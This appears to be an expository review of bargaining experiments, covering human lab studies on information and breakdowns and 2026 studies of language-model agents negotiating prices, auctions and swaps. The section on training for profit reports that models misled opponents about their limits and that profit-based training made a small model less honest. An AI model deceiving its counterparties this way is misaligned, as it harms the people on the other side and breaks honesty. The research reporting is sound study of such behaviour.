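*Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) describes an experiment that Roth and Malouf had published in 1979. Pairs of players at separate computer terminals bargained by typed message over how to divide 100 lottery tickets. A player with 60 tickets had a 60% chance of winning their own cash prize. If the pair didn't agree, both players got nothing. In one game, the prizes were $1.25 and $3.75. Eleven pairs saw both prizes, while in eight other pairs each player saw only their own.

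The tickets solve a problem with bargaining over cash. A cautious player may accept less money than a bold one to avoid a breakdown, and an experimenter can't easily measure caution. With tickets, each player ends up with either the prize or nothing, so cautious and bold players should both want as many tickets as they can get. A player should also prefer one ticket to none, however large the other player's prize is. So in standard theory, seeing both prizes should make no difference.

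Players who saw only their own prizes divided the 100 lottery tickets almost equally. When both players saw both prizes, the one with the smaller prize got an average of 35 more tickets. A gap of 50, with 75 tickets against 25, would have given each player the same expected winnings, about 94 cents. Roth (1986), in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, reports that the agreements reached when players saw both prizes clustered around two divisions, equal tickets and equal expected winnings. Both are easy to defend as fair, but each favours a different player, so seeing both prizes gave the players a new reason to disagree.

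*Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) reviews a 1981 follow-up that stated the prizes in chips with a cash value. Some players knew how many chips were in the other's prize but not what those chips were worth, and they still divided the tickets about equally. They could have made the same arguments about unequal chips that the earlier players had made about unequal money. This suggests that the players responded to inequality that mattered to them, not just to having more to argue with.

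### Knowing what the other side knows

Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, separated the effects of what each player knew. One player's prize was $20 and the other's was $5, and they showed both prizes to neither player, to one of them or to both. In half of the pairs, the players learned who had seen both prizes from instructions that both knew they shared. This made it common knowledge, meaning that each player knew it, knew that the other knew it, and so on. In the remaining pairs, each player knew only that the opponent might or might not have seen both prizes.

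The table gives the share of pairs that failed to agree, which comes from *Nash Bargaining*, a set of lecture slides about these experiments.

| Who saw both prizes | Common knowledge of who had seen them | No common knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | 17% | 26% |

Complete information did not reduce breakdowns. When both players had seen both prizes and each knew the other had, 17% of pairs failed to agree, compared with 14% when both knew that neither had seen the other's prize. The difference is small and may be due to chance.

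The disagreement rate was highest, at 33%, when only the $5 player had seen both prizes and that player did not know what the other had seen. Knowing both prizes gives the $5 player a reason to ask for 80 of the tickets, but the $20 player, who hasn't seen the smaller prize, may honestly doubt that it is only $5. Roth's explanation is that the $5 player can't tell whether this doubt is honest or a bluff. When both players knew that the $20 player had seen only one prize, the rate was 19%.

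Two players can also have the same facts without having complete information. When both had seen both prizes but neither was sure the other had, 26% of pairs failed to agree, compared with 17% when it was common knowledge that both had seen them. The pairs with common knowledge had no extra facts about the prizes, but each player knew that neither could plausibly claim ignorance.

In the pairs without common knowledge, $5 players who had seen both prizes won more tickets when they reached a deal but reached fewer deals. Roth reports that the two effects cancelled out, so holding out neither raised nor lowered their winnings on average. For example, a player who always settles for 50 tickets and fails to agree 8% of the time averages 46 tickets. A player who fails to agree 33% of the time would need about 69 tickets per deal to match that average. Roth compares this behaviour to private-information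 models in which a bargainer proves the strength of their position by accepting a higher risk of breakdown.

These experiments test the fairness view better than they test the private-information view. In a wage dispute, the firm's hidden profits determine what it can pay. In these experiments, the hidden prize did not affect the worst terms a player should accept, so revealing it could not remove the uncertainty about those terms that blocks agreement in screening models. It could only change what the players thought was fair or what they thought they could get.

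Roth and Schoumaker tested whether such expectations matter. One player had a $40 prize and the other a $10 prize, and both knew this. Two groups played their first 15 games against a computer that the experimenters presented as another person. In these games, one group got used to dividing the tickets 20 to 80, which equalises expected winnings, and the other got used to dividing them equally. When the players then bargained with members of their own group, their results depended on what they had learned to expect. So even when two people know all the facts, whether they agree may depend on whether they expect the same division.

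### When only one side knows the size of the pie

The experiment in Forsythe, Kennan and Sopher (1991), *An Experimental Analysis of Strikes in Bargaining Games with One-Sided Private Information*, more closely resembled a dispute over hidden profits. Two players bargained over how to divide a sum of money, called the pie. One player knew its size, while the other knew only the two possible sizes and the chance of each. They could exchange messages freely, and a failure to agree counted as a strike.

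In theory, strikes should occur only when the pie is small, and only if

small pie ÷ large pie < chance of the large pie.

When the two sizes are equally likely, the large pie has to be more than double the small one, as in the earlier screening example.

Forsythe and colleagues compared games that met this condition with games that did not, and found the condition very helpful in explaining when strikes occurred. However, Tournadre and Villeval point out that players sometimes failed to agree even when the pie was large and the condition did not hold. Forsythe and colleagues also found that players differed a good deal in their altruism and attitudes to risk, and an experimenter can't make these traits common knowledge.

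This is good evidence for the private-information view because it supports a prediction about when private information should cause bargaining to break down and when it shouldn't. But in all of these games, one player knew more than the other. The comparison is between games where the possible pie sizes were far apart and games where they were close together, so it doesn't measure what would happen if the uninformed player also knew the size of the pie.

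Camerer and colleagues extended the design to six equally likely pie sizes, from $1 to $6 in whole dollars. Only one of the two players knew the size. The 110 participants each played 120 rounds, with a new partner every time. Each player moved a marker along a scale to propose how much the uninformed player should get. If the markers did not match within about ten seconds, both players got nothing.

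A higher rate of breakdown over small pies discourages the informed player from understating the pie. If players always split the true pie equally, an informed player with $6 would keep $3. But the player could claim that the pie was $5, hand over $2.50 and keep $3.50. If only 86% of $5 pies end in a deal, lying earns an average of about $3, no more than telling the truth. The table shows the agreement rates that follow from this reasoning, both if players insist on equal splits and if they give up equality on large pies to avoid breakdowns.

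| Size of pie | Observed agreement rate | Predicted with equal splits | Predicted if players put avoiding breakdowns first |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 42% | 29% | 40% |
| $2 | 48% | 43% | 60% |
| $3 | 54% | 57% | 80% |
| $4 | 69% | 71% | 100% |
| $5 | 73% | 86% | 100% |
| $6 | 81% | 100% | 100% |

The agreement rate rose with the size of the pie, as the theory predicts, but neither set of predicted figures matches the results exactly. Both imply that every $6 pie will end in a deal, but 19% did not. Some pairs may have failed to agree because they ran out of time, not because of private information, since more than half of all deals came in the last two seconds.

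Camerer and colleagues also tried to predict breakdowns from the players' behaviour. They trained a statistical model on 34 features of the bargaining, such as the gap between the markers and the time since either had moved, using seven of the eight sessions, and tested it on the eighth. After the first two seconds, it predicted breakdowns about as well as a model given only the size of the pie, and a model given both kinds of information did better than either. A deal was less likely when the uninformed player opened with a high demand. It was also less likely when the players disagreed about which equal split to use, for example when one held out for half of $4 and the other for half of $6.

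The size of the pie is hidden in this game, but behaviour improves the prediction even when the model includes that size, so the hidden information can't be the whole explanation. The result also recalls Kennan's objection that parties should be able to avoid a strike they can predict. Camerer and colleagues note that players who knew the warning signs should change course, which would make the signs useless for prediction. People with ten seconds to bargain probably don't notice the signs, but a mediator in a longer dispute might.

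Tournadre and Villeval tested Kuhn and Gu's idea that a union can learn from earlier negotiations at similar firms. Two players in the role of unions bargained one after the other, each with a different firm. Each firm had a 70% chance of having 100 to divide and otherwise had 30, and only the firm knew which. The union made a single demand, which the firm accepted or refused. If the first firm had 30, there was an 80% chance that the second did too. A second union that inferred from a strike at the first firm that it had only 30 could expect no more than 20 on average from demanding 100, so it would do better to demand 30.

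Most second unions lowered their demands after a strike. Strikes became less common when the second union saw the first union's beliefs and demand as well as the result, but the fall was not significant when it saw only the result. Tournadre and Villeval attribute this to the firms' preference for fair shares. A refusal might mean that the firm was poor or that a rich firm thought the demand was greedy, so a union that sees only the refusal may misread it.

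### Breakdowns with nothing to hide

Breakdowns also occur when neither side has private information. Sopher (1990), in *Bargaining and the Joint-Cost Theory of Strikes*, gave players complete information and had them divide a sum that shrank with each period they failed to agree. Strikes were frequent and did not disappear over time, although screening and signalling models would predict an immediate deal. The results gave some support to the joint-cost theory, in which strikes are rarer when their combined cost to the two sides is higher.

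Roth went further in a 1995 review, which Bolton and Katok (1998) cite in *Reinterpreting Arbitration's Narcotic Effect*. He found that bargaining broke down about as often in experiments with complete information as in those with incomplete information, and that field studies reported similar rates. He therefore doubted that private-information models had identified the underlying cause. His doubt is reasonable, but similar rates in separate experiments are weak evidence for it because the experiments also differ in their rules and stakes. Varying the information within a single experiment is a better test.

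### From private to complete information

In *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2021) ran such a test at the University of Valencia, with 510 participants in the main comparison. A buyer and a seller bargained over three items. For each item, the experimenters drew the buyer's value and the seller's cost at random from 0 to 33, so about half of the items were worth trading. In some pairs, each bargainer knew only their own values or costs. In others, they also knew the total surplus but not which items it came from, and in the rest they knew all the values and costs. After the first minute, the negotiation had a 4% chance of ending abruptly every ten seconds.

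A buyer who knows only the total surplus can still get the right items traded if the buyer may offer a single price for several items. Suppose the buyer values each of items A, B and C at 50, and the seller's costs are 40, 90 and 40. The two should trade A and C, for a surplus of 20. The buyer knows this total but not the seller's costs. For each possible combination of items, the buyer can offer what the combination is worth to the buyer minus 10, which is 40 for any one item, 90 for any two and 140 for all three. The seller makes 10 by selling A and C together and nothing or a loss on any other combination, so the seller chooses A and C, and each side gets half of the surplus. This method doesn't work if the buyer has to make a separate offer for each item, because the buyer doesn't know how much of the surplus comes from each one.

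Bochet and colleagues first looked at items with a surplus of at most 8, about a quarter of the range of values. As in the earlier example of a buyer and a seller with hidden values, purely self-interested players with private information should not trade these items even under the best procedure.

| What the pair knew | Low-surplus items traded |
|---|---|
| Only their own figures | 57% |
| The total surplus, with separate offers for each item | 54% |
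| The total surplus, with combined offers allowed | 72% |
| All values and costs | 81% |

Players agreed more often when they had more information, as the private-information view predicts. Knowing the total surplus helped only when they could combine items. The agreement rates did not match the theory, however. It predicts that no low-surplus items will trade under private information, but more than half did. Under complete information all of them should have traded, and about a fifth did not.

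However, information did not increase the total gains from trade. Pairs achieved between 75% and 82% of the possible surplus in every treatment, and the differences were not significant. When the surplus was small, pairs achieved about half of it if they did not know its size and between 75% and 80% if they did. When it was large, knowing its size reduced the share they achieved from nearly all of it to between 75% and 80%.

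The harm seems to come from how people bargain once they know how much is at stake. Under complete information, more than 15% of offers repeated the player's previous demand, compared with less than 5% under private information. Pairs with complete information were also less likely to agree if either player had tried to keep more than half of the money in a separate game, or if the players were more willing to take risks. A buyer who knows the surplus is 40 can see exactly how much a stubborn seller is keeping, and may also think it worth risking a breakdown to get more.

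These links with selfishness and risk are correlations, so they support this explanation without proving it. The experiment had only 51 independent groups of players across its six main treatments, so it could have missed a modest change in the total gains. But Bochet and colleagues point to a similar pattern outside the laboratory. In the American wholesale used-car market, Bradley Larsen estimated that private information should cause very little inefficiency, yet bargaining fell 12% to 23% short of full efficiency.

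### An unpredictable arbitrator

Neither side knows what an arbitrator will award. If people dislike risk, this shared uncertainty should encourage them to settle, just as the gamble between 200 and nothing widened the contract zone in the earlier lawsuit.

Orley Ashenfelter and co-authors tested this in 1992 by having pairs of players divide a sum, with a randomly drawn award if they failed to agree. Bolton and Katok report that disputes were more common with an arbitrator than without one, but less common when the uncertainty was more costly. This suggests that some people settle to avoid an unpredictable award. But Ashenfelter and co-authors found no strong evidence that their players disliked risk in general, and Bolton and Katok suggest that players may enjoy a small gamble but not a large one.

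In Bolton and Katok's version, pairs of players divided 100 chips. Both players proposed a division at the same time. If the proposals did not match, each player saw the other's and chose whether to accept it or insist on their own. If both insisted, there was a dispute. Each player knew that a chip was worth 24 cents to both of them, and both saw a list of the arbitrator's past awards.

Without an arbitrator, both players got nothing after a dispute. Disputes occurred in 18% of the first six rounds and 7% of the next six. With an arbitrator who gave each player about 45 chips, the figures were 37% and 22%. Four more groups played six rounds without an arbitrator and then six with one. The table shows the arbitrator's approximate awards in these groups and the dispute rates without and with one.

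| Average award to each player (chips) | Standard deviation | Disputes without arbitrator | Disputes with arbitrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 40 | 7.5 | 12% | 22% |
| 45 and 45 | 3.25 | 20% | 40% |
| 50 and 50 | 15 | 13% | 44% |
| 65 and 35 | 15 | 14% | 67% |

In the first two rows, unpredictability seems to deter disputes, but the less predictable arbitrator also gave the players fewer chips on average. The third row suggests that the lost chips matter more. Its awards were far less predictable than those in the second row, but the players lost nothing on average by going to arbitration, and they had about as many disputes. The evidence that shared uncertainty alone prevents breakdowns is therefore weak. In the last group, the arbitrator's known bias may have caused disputes by giving one player a reason to reject an equal split.

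Pairs with an arbitrator failed to agree more often but lost fewer chips. In the last six rounds, pairs who always had an arbitrator failed to agree in 22% of rounds and lost about 10 chips each time, an average of about 2 chips per round. Pairs who never had one failed to agree in 7% of rounds but lost all 100 chips each time, an average of about 7 chips per round.

Bolton and Katok's players had complete information about each other's payoffs and no case file to interpret in their own favour, yet nearly a fifth of the early rounds without an arbitrator ended in a dispute. Dispute rates were similar among Ashenfelter's players, whose information about each other's payoffs was incomplete. In Bolton and Katok's games, where each player kept the same partner, disputes became less common with experience. Players tended to moderate their demands after a dispute, though more slowly when they had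 an arbitrator to fall back on.

### Talking before dealing

How people communicate can affect whether they reach a deal as much as what they know. *Using Machine Learning to understand Bargaining Experiments* (Camerer, Chen and colleagues, 2019) summarises experiments in which both sides have private information, including a 2002 study by Kathleen Valley and colleagues. People who can talk face to face or exchange messages reach agreement more often than theory predicts. When each player can make only one offer and cannot use words, breakdowns are more common and the theory predicts behaviour surprisingly well.

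Camerer, Chen and colleagues note that people in related experiments share more of their private information than self-interest would justify. Theorists would expect talk to achieve little, because players can lie about what they know. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem assumes that people misstate their values whenever they gain by it, so more honest people can reach deals that the theorem rules out.

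Talking may help under complete information too. Roth and Malouf describe a 1975 experiment by Rudy Nydegger and Guillermo Owen, in which 30 pairs sat at a table and bargained over about a dollar. All 30 agreed. Ten of the pairs divided chips that were worth twice as much to one player as to the other, and in all ten each player earned 40 cents. Roth and Murnighan's players faced a similar choice between equal tickets and equal money, but they bargained anonymously by computer, and 17% of the pairs with complete information failed to agree. The comparison suggests that breakdowns under complete information depend partly on the setting, though ten pairs are too few to show that meeting in person made the difference.

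The table below covers the experiments that varied what the players knew and compared how often bargaining broke down. The percentages for Bochet and colleagues count only low-surplus items, so they are not comparable with the others.

| Study | What the experimenters revealed | To whom | Breakdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and Murnighan | Both prizes, with common knowledge | Both players | 14% to 17% |
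| Roth and Murnighan | Both prizes, without common knowledge | Both players | 8% to 26% |
| Roth and Murnighan | Both prizes, without common knowledge | Only the player with the smaller prize | 8% to 33% |
| Roth and Murnighan | Both prizes, without common knowledge | Only the player with the larger prize | 8% to 17% |
| Tournadre and Villeval | The result of an earlier negotiation | The uninformed side | No significant fall |
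| Tournadre and Villeval | The result, and the first union's belief and demand | The uninformed side | Fewer strikes |
| Bochet and colleagues | The total surplus, with combined offers allowed | Both players | 43% to 28% |
| Bochet and colleagues | All values and costs | Both players | 43% to 19%, with no significant change in total gains |

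## AI agents bargaining with more and with less information

Bochet and colleagues changed what human bargainers knew and kept the rest of the game the same. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of comparison on ten language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In their simplest game, two copies of the same model play a seller and a buyer, who take turns naming a price for one item. The item has a cost to the seller and a value to the buyer, and both have instructions to make as much money as possible, with no credit for agreement or fairness. They may exchange two, four or six messages, and whoever sends the last message can only accept or refuse. If they don't agree, both get nothing.

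The game has three levels of information. At the lowest, the seller knows its cost, the buyer knows its value, and both know that costs and values are equally likely to fall anywhere from 20 to 100. At the middle level, both sides also learn that some price would suit them both, but not what it is. At the highest, both sides see both the cost and the value. Erdogan and colleagues used 15 pairs of cost and value, all of which allowed a price that suited both sides. Each model played every pair twice, once with the seller starting and once with the buyer, so each result rests on 30 negotiations.

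### One item, two sides

With two messages, whoever starts makes a single final offer, as in the screening models. Suppose a seller's cost is 35 and it knows only the range of buyers' values. If it asks for a price *p*, it earns *p* − 35 when the buyer's value is at least *p*, which has probability (100 − *p*)/80. The best price is halfway between 35 and 100, or 67.5, although half of the buyers who could have made a deal will refuse it. Learning that a deal is possible doesn't change this price, because it rules out only buyers with values below 35, who would have refused anyway. If the seller instead learns that the buyer's value is exactly 60, it asks for slightly less than 60 and the buyer accepts. In theory, full information should end the breakdowns and give nearly all of the surplus to whoever makes the final offer, while knowing only that a deal is possible should have no effect.

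In the two cases that Erdogan and colleagues highlight, full information raised the agreement rate, but the deals became much less equal. The evenness score in the table is 4*s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is one side's share of the surplus. An equal split scores 1, a 70–30 split scores 0.84 and a 95–5 split scores 0.19.

| Model and message limit | Information | Agreement rate | Evenness of the deals |
|---|---|---|---|
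| GPT-5.1, four messages | Middle | 70% | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.1, four messages | Full | 93% | 0.24 |
| Grok 4.7, six messages | Middle | 80% | 0.89 |
| Grok 4.7, six messages | Full | 100% | 0.17 |

GPT-5.1 made seven more deals out of 30, and Grok 4.7 made six more. These large changes come from two of the thirty combinations of model and message limit, so they are a poor guide to the average effect. For all ten models, Erdogan and colleagues report a combined score that counts a failure to agree as zero. With six messages, full information raised this score for seven models, including GPT-6 Sol (from 0.71 to 0.83), and lowered it for GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.7. Grok 4.7's score fell from 0.71 to 0.17 even though it reached a deal every time, so a lower combined score doesn't necessarily mean more breakdowns.

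The side that started often took most of the surplus. With two messages and full information, GPT-5.1 sellers got 97.3% of it in deals where they made the offer and 0.4% where the buyer did. The responder who dislikes inequality in the earlier example would have rejected any offer below 25%. But these agents were instructed to ignore fairness, so they may have accepted tiny shares because of the instructions and not because of the models.

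Longer talks made several models' deals more even. GPT-6 Luna's evenness score under full information rose from 0.02 with two messages to 0.83 with six. But Grok 4.7 sellers still got 98.7% of the surplus when they started a six-message negotiation. GPT-5.1 often bargained up to the deadline. With six messages and full information, it made its last possible offer in 17 of 30 negotiations, and in 13 of those 17 it asked for more than in its previous offer. At the middle information level, it made its last possible offer in only 5 of 30.

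Some failures at the lower levels of information were simple mistakes. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a price that would lose it money in 8 of 90 negotiations at the lowest level, 5 of 90 at the middle level and none with full information. The software blocked these deals, so both sides got nothing. An agent should be able to recognise a loss from its own figure alone. In one case, a buyer with a value of 41.4 accepted a price of 55, even though it calculated the loss and recommended refusing in the private note it wrote with its decision. For this model at least, full information may help partly by preventing such mistakes, which are unrelated to screening or signalling.

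In another negotiation at the lowest level, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller had a cost of 22.4 and a GPT-5.1 buyer had a value of 26.6. The buyer offered 23.3, then 25, then 26, and each time the seller replied that the price was below its cost. The buyer's notes show that it came to believe the cost was above 25. This bluff fits private-information models until the last message, when the seller refused 26. A rational bluffer would have accepted, because accepting would have earned it 3.6 and refusing earned it nothing.

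Information also helped more when the contract zone was small. Erdogan and colleagues paired four of the models with each other and found that when the surplus was 15 or less, full information raised the combined score in all six pairings, by 8 to 78 points out of 100. When the surplus was above 35, full information lowered the score by 13 to 28 points in the three pairings that included GPT-5.1. This is probably because agents can easily miss a narrow contract zone if they don't know where it is. They can find a wide one without exact figures, so having those figures mainly helps one side claim more.

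### When everyone names a price at once

In Erdogan and colleagues' auctions, full information made agents miss deals. Three buyers and three sellers, all copies of one model, each submit a single price without seeing anyone else's. The auction pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair trades at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. At the middle level of information, agents know the ranking of buyers by value and of sellers by cost. At the highest level, they know everyone's exact value or cost. The table shows the share of the possible gains that five of the models achieved over 30 auctions.

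| Model | Gains with rankings | Gains with exact figures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 64% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 99% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 92% |

Exact figures lowered the total gains for all ten models except Gemini 3.7 Flash. The auctions nearly always matched the right buyers with the right sellers, so the losses came from pairs in which the buyer bid less than the seller asked. With exact figures, sellers set prices further above their costs with all ten models, and buyers bid further below their values with all but Gemini 3.7 Flash.

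The two games give different results because an auction bidder cannot respond to the other side's price. Suppose a buyer values an item at 80 and the seller's cost is 40. If neither knows the other's figure, the seller might ask for only 50 and the buyer might bid 70, each for fear of losing the deal, and they trade at 60. If both know both figures, the seller asks for 70 because the buyer can afford it, and the buyer bids 50 because the seller can afford to take it. The bid is below the asking price, so they miss a deal worth 40. In the two-party game the seller may also ask for 70, but the buyer sees that price and can still accept it, so hard bargaining leads to an unequal deal rather than no deal.

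The results from auctions where a missed trade lost the most value fit this explanation. When even the least valuable worthwhile trade would have gained 35 to 50, exact figures reduced the number of trades for nine models. When it would have gained only 2 to 8, several models completed more trades with exact figures, presumably because the figures helped them find the few prices that would work.

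Letting agents try again may be enough to prevent breakdowns. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), a buyer and a seller also named prices at the same time, but they could try again, for up to six rounds, if the prices did not meet. With full information, the five models tested reached a deal in 398 of 400 negotiations. The models and instructions were different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

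### Giving the figures to a mediator

In Erdogan and colleagues' third game, two agents swap goods, and knowing exact values can lead them to a deal with a smaller total gain without causing a breakdown. Suppose A has three units of X to trade and B has three units of Y. A values each X at 45 and each Y at 55, while B values each X at 95 and each Y at 5. If they swap all three units, A gains 30 and B gains 270, for a total of 300. If A instead offers one X for all three Y, A gains 120 and B gains 80, so the total falls to 200. An A that knows B's exact values can see that B would gain from this offer, while one that knows only that B prefers X to Y can't tell whether B would accept it.

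When exact values replaced rankings, GPT-6 Sol's gains fell from 98% of the maximum to 91%, and its agents made more counteroffers that raised their own gain but lowered the total. Claude Sonnet 5's gains rose from 72% to 86%, because its agents proposed better trades. With ten goods instead of two, good trades are harder to find, and exact values helped nine of the ten models.

Erdogan and colleagues then added a mediator for four of the models, in 30 markets. A third copy of the model proposed a trade meant to maximise the total gain, and each side privately accepted or rejected it. With exact values, the mediator came close to the maximum. When the same models negotiated directly, they did better with rankings than with exact values. The mediator also had a different goal from the negotiators and followed a different procedure, so the experiment can't show that keeping the exact figures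 from the two sides improved the result.

Direct negotiation worked better than mediation when the mediator knew only how each side ranked its preferences, or nothing about them, because the agents could learn from each other as they talked. In a smaller test with six markets, extending talks from two messages to twelve raised GPT-5.1's gains by 31 percentage points when agents knew only their own values, but by only 3 points when they had full information. Conversation can thus make up for some of the information that agents lack at the start.

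### Agreement that comes late

Even when most negotiations end in a deal, delay can cause a loss. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller and a buyer have ten rounds to agree on how many units the buyer will order and the total price. The buyer knows whether demand for the product is high or low, while the seller thinks the two are equally likely.

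In the main comparison, the agents reached agreement in all but 24 of 2,160 negotiations (98.9%). But they took 2.98 rounds on average, while fully rational bargainers would have taken 1.25. In theory, if the buyer makes the first offer, that offer reveals the level of demand and the seller accepts it. If the seller goes first, a buyer with high demand accepts at once, while a buyer with low demand refuses and makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts in the second round. This averages 1 round when the buyer starts and 1.5 when the seller does, or 1.25 overall.

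Each round of delay made a deal worth less, as each week of a strike does. If both sides discount by 10% a round, a deal in the third round is worth 81% of the same deal in the first. Depending on the discount rates, the agents lost between 21% and 34% of the surplus to delay. A strike destroys real output, but these agents exchanged messages in seconds and lost value only under a formula in their instructions. Liang and Xu therefore treat the figure as a stress test, not as an estimate of what slow agents would cost a company.

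Private information probably did not cause most of this delay. If it had, negotiations should have taken half a round longer when the seller started, but they took almost exactly the same time (2.99 rounds against 2.97). Buyers with low demand should have taken half a round longer than those with high demand, but took only a fifth of a round longer. Every buyer had private information, so there is no group with complete information for comparison. Some of the delay was also useful. The strongest models took longer than the weakest, 3.25 rounds against 2.75, but their contracts captured 99% of the possible surplus before discounting, compared with 91%.

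### Deals that should have failed

A loss-making deal is the opposite error to a breakdown. If a buyer can pay at most 40 and a seller needs at least 50, there is no contract zone, meaning no price that suits both. Any deal then leaves at least one of them worse off than walking away, so raising the agreement rate does harm. Most of the human experiments had no such cases, because there was always something to divide.

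Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, tested for both errors. Five models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, bargained with each other and with themselves in 15,000 negotiations over the prices of consumer goods. Neither side knew the other's price limit or whether a deal was possible, and in a third of the negotiations no deal was possible.

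Where a deal was possible, the models' average agreement rates ranged from 86% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 98% for o3, both as buyers. Tougher bargaining was not associated with more breakdowns. As a seller, o3 opened at three times its cost, then lowered its price quickly, and it won the largest share of the surplus in both roles. Gemini 2.5 Flash made the biggest concessions of any buyer but reached the fewest deals. In a screening model with one final offer, asking for more means risking more refusals, but an agent with ten rounds can ask for a lot at first and still concede in time to reach a deal.

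When no price could benefit both sides, the agents usually walked away. But weaker sellers sometimes sold to o3 at a loss. GPT-4.1 did so in 11.5% of these negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. In Liang and Xu's study, the weakest models reached agreement 97% of the time, but 19% of their negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for one side, compared with none among the strongest models.

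Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 to negotiate, first by having them imitate negotiations by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. This made the larger version much choosier as a seller against GPT-4.1, and its agreement rate fell from 97% to 49%. The rate rose to 99% after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The sellers had the same information and opponent throughout, so training changed the breakdown rate by about 50 percentage points, more than information did in any of the experiments described here.

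The second stage of training, reinforcement learning, also brought back loss-making deals. When the smaller version played as a seller against GPT-4.1 and no deal could benefit both sides, it made a deal anyway in 4% of negotiations before training, 0.5% after imitation and 4% after reinforcement learning. The profit-based part of the reward was zero both for walking away and for making a loss, so the model had little reason to prefer walking away. Bergemann and colleagues suggest adding an explicit penalty for deals that break an agent's limit.

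### Knowing what the other side wants

Roth and Murnighan's players did not agree more often when both could see both prizes, and two experiments with AI agents had a similar result. Miceli-Barone and colleagues told agents the other side's exact limit. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, colour and warranty, and gave them a ranked list of the other side's priorities. The table shows how many negotiations failed. The first column of figures combines all five models that Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested, and the second covers a single model, Qwen3-235B.

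| Who knew about the other side | Failures in 400 (Miceli-Barone and colleagues) | Failures in 100 (Cosentino and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 13 |
| Only the buyer | 3 | 12 |
| Only the seller | 4 | 22 |
| Both | 2 | 14 |

The unusually high number of failures when only the seller knew the other side's priorities, 22, may be due to chance. When Cosentino and colleagues repeated the condition in which neither side was informed, as part of another test, 5 negotiations failed, compared with 13 the first time.

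Private information had little chance to cause breakdowns in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' game. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's limit was always between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00, and an agent that did not know the other's limit still knew its range. A price of $2.10 would therefore suit both sides whatever their actual limits were. The buyer's and seller's ranges overlapped in the games of Erdogan and colleagues and of Bergemann and colleagues, as Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem requires, and failures were more common there. The near-absence of breakdowns over rice and table salt is therefore weak evidence that information doesn't matter.

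Extra information did not reliably help the agent that had it. Cosentino and colleagues read the agents' written reasoning and found that informed agents identified the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly. Yet on a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is ideal, the seller's average result fell from 0.45 to 0.40 when only the seller was informed, while the buyer's rose from 0.65 to 0.72. Informed sellers tended to offer what the buyer wanted without asking for much in return. These averages exclude failed negotiations. If failures count as zero for both sides, the combined result falls from about 0.95 to 0.87.

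Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to plan each offer as an exchange, stating what they would give up and what they wanted in return. This did not make the deals more efficient, and among informed agents the failure rate rose from 13% to 20%. The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues found a similar reversal in all five of their models. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both sides and only the seller knew the other side's limit, the buyer took 70% of the surplus. The uninformed side tended to open with an extreme price, and the informed side moved towards it. Erdogan and colleagues' results suggest that the order of play matters too. In two-message negotiations, knowing both figures raised sellers' profits in all ten models when they made the offer, but almost never helped when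 they responded to one.

### Training for profit

Agents that make poor use of their information can learn to use it more aggressively. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward equal to its share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. GPT-5.2 then rated its honesty from 0 (an outright lie about its limit) to 4, with 2 meaning that it withheld damaging facts without misleading anyone. The five models they had tested earlier scored only 1.0 to 1.3 when they knew the other side's limit and the other side did not know theirs, so these models misled their opponents even without being trained for profit.

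Training a seller for profit when it knew the buyer's limit lowered its honesty score by 0.44 with one training method and 0.72 with another, and its agreement rate by 13 and 28 percentage points respectively. The seller still earned more on average, because higher prices more than made up for the lost deals. The union in the screening example makes the same trade-off when it risks a strike. With the second method, the average price was slightly above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on the average deal.

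A company can also deceive its own agent. Kirshner, Pan and Wu (2026), in *Talking terms*, had AI agents negotiate supply contracts in which the supplier's cost was public, private, ambiguous or false. When the supplier's agent believed its costs were higher than they were, the supplier did better, but the retailer did worse and the supply chain as a whole was less efficient. Such a false belief could also cause a breakdown. Suppose the true cost is 40, the supplier's agent believes it is 55, and the retailer can pay at most 50. The agent will refuse every price the retailer can afford, and will sincerely say that it can't go lower. The agents couldn't save this deal by being more honest or by reading each other better, because the false figure came from the supplier itself.

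Kirshner and colleagues compared their agents with people who had played the same game. The agents were more willing to agree, which made the supply chain more efficient but may have made the division of profits less equal.

### Too few failures to study

Most of these agents had nothing real to win or lose. Erdogan and colleagues describe one exception, Project Deal, a week-long trial in December 2025 in which Anthropic's Claude agents bargained on behalf of about seventy people and closed 186 deals for real goods worth more than $4,000. Liang and Xu report that more capable agents got better prices in that trial, which is evidence about ability rather than information.

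Erdogan and colleagues ran all ten models at a low reasoning-effort setting. More reasoning might prevent mistakes like Claude Sonnet 5's, leaving fewer for full information to correct. It might also make agents better at exploiting what they know. The study's margins of error cover differences between markets, but not the chance that a model would act differently if it played the same market again.

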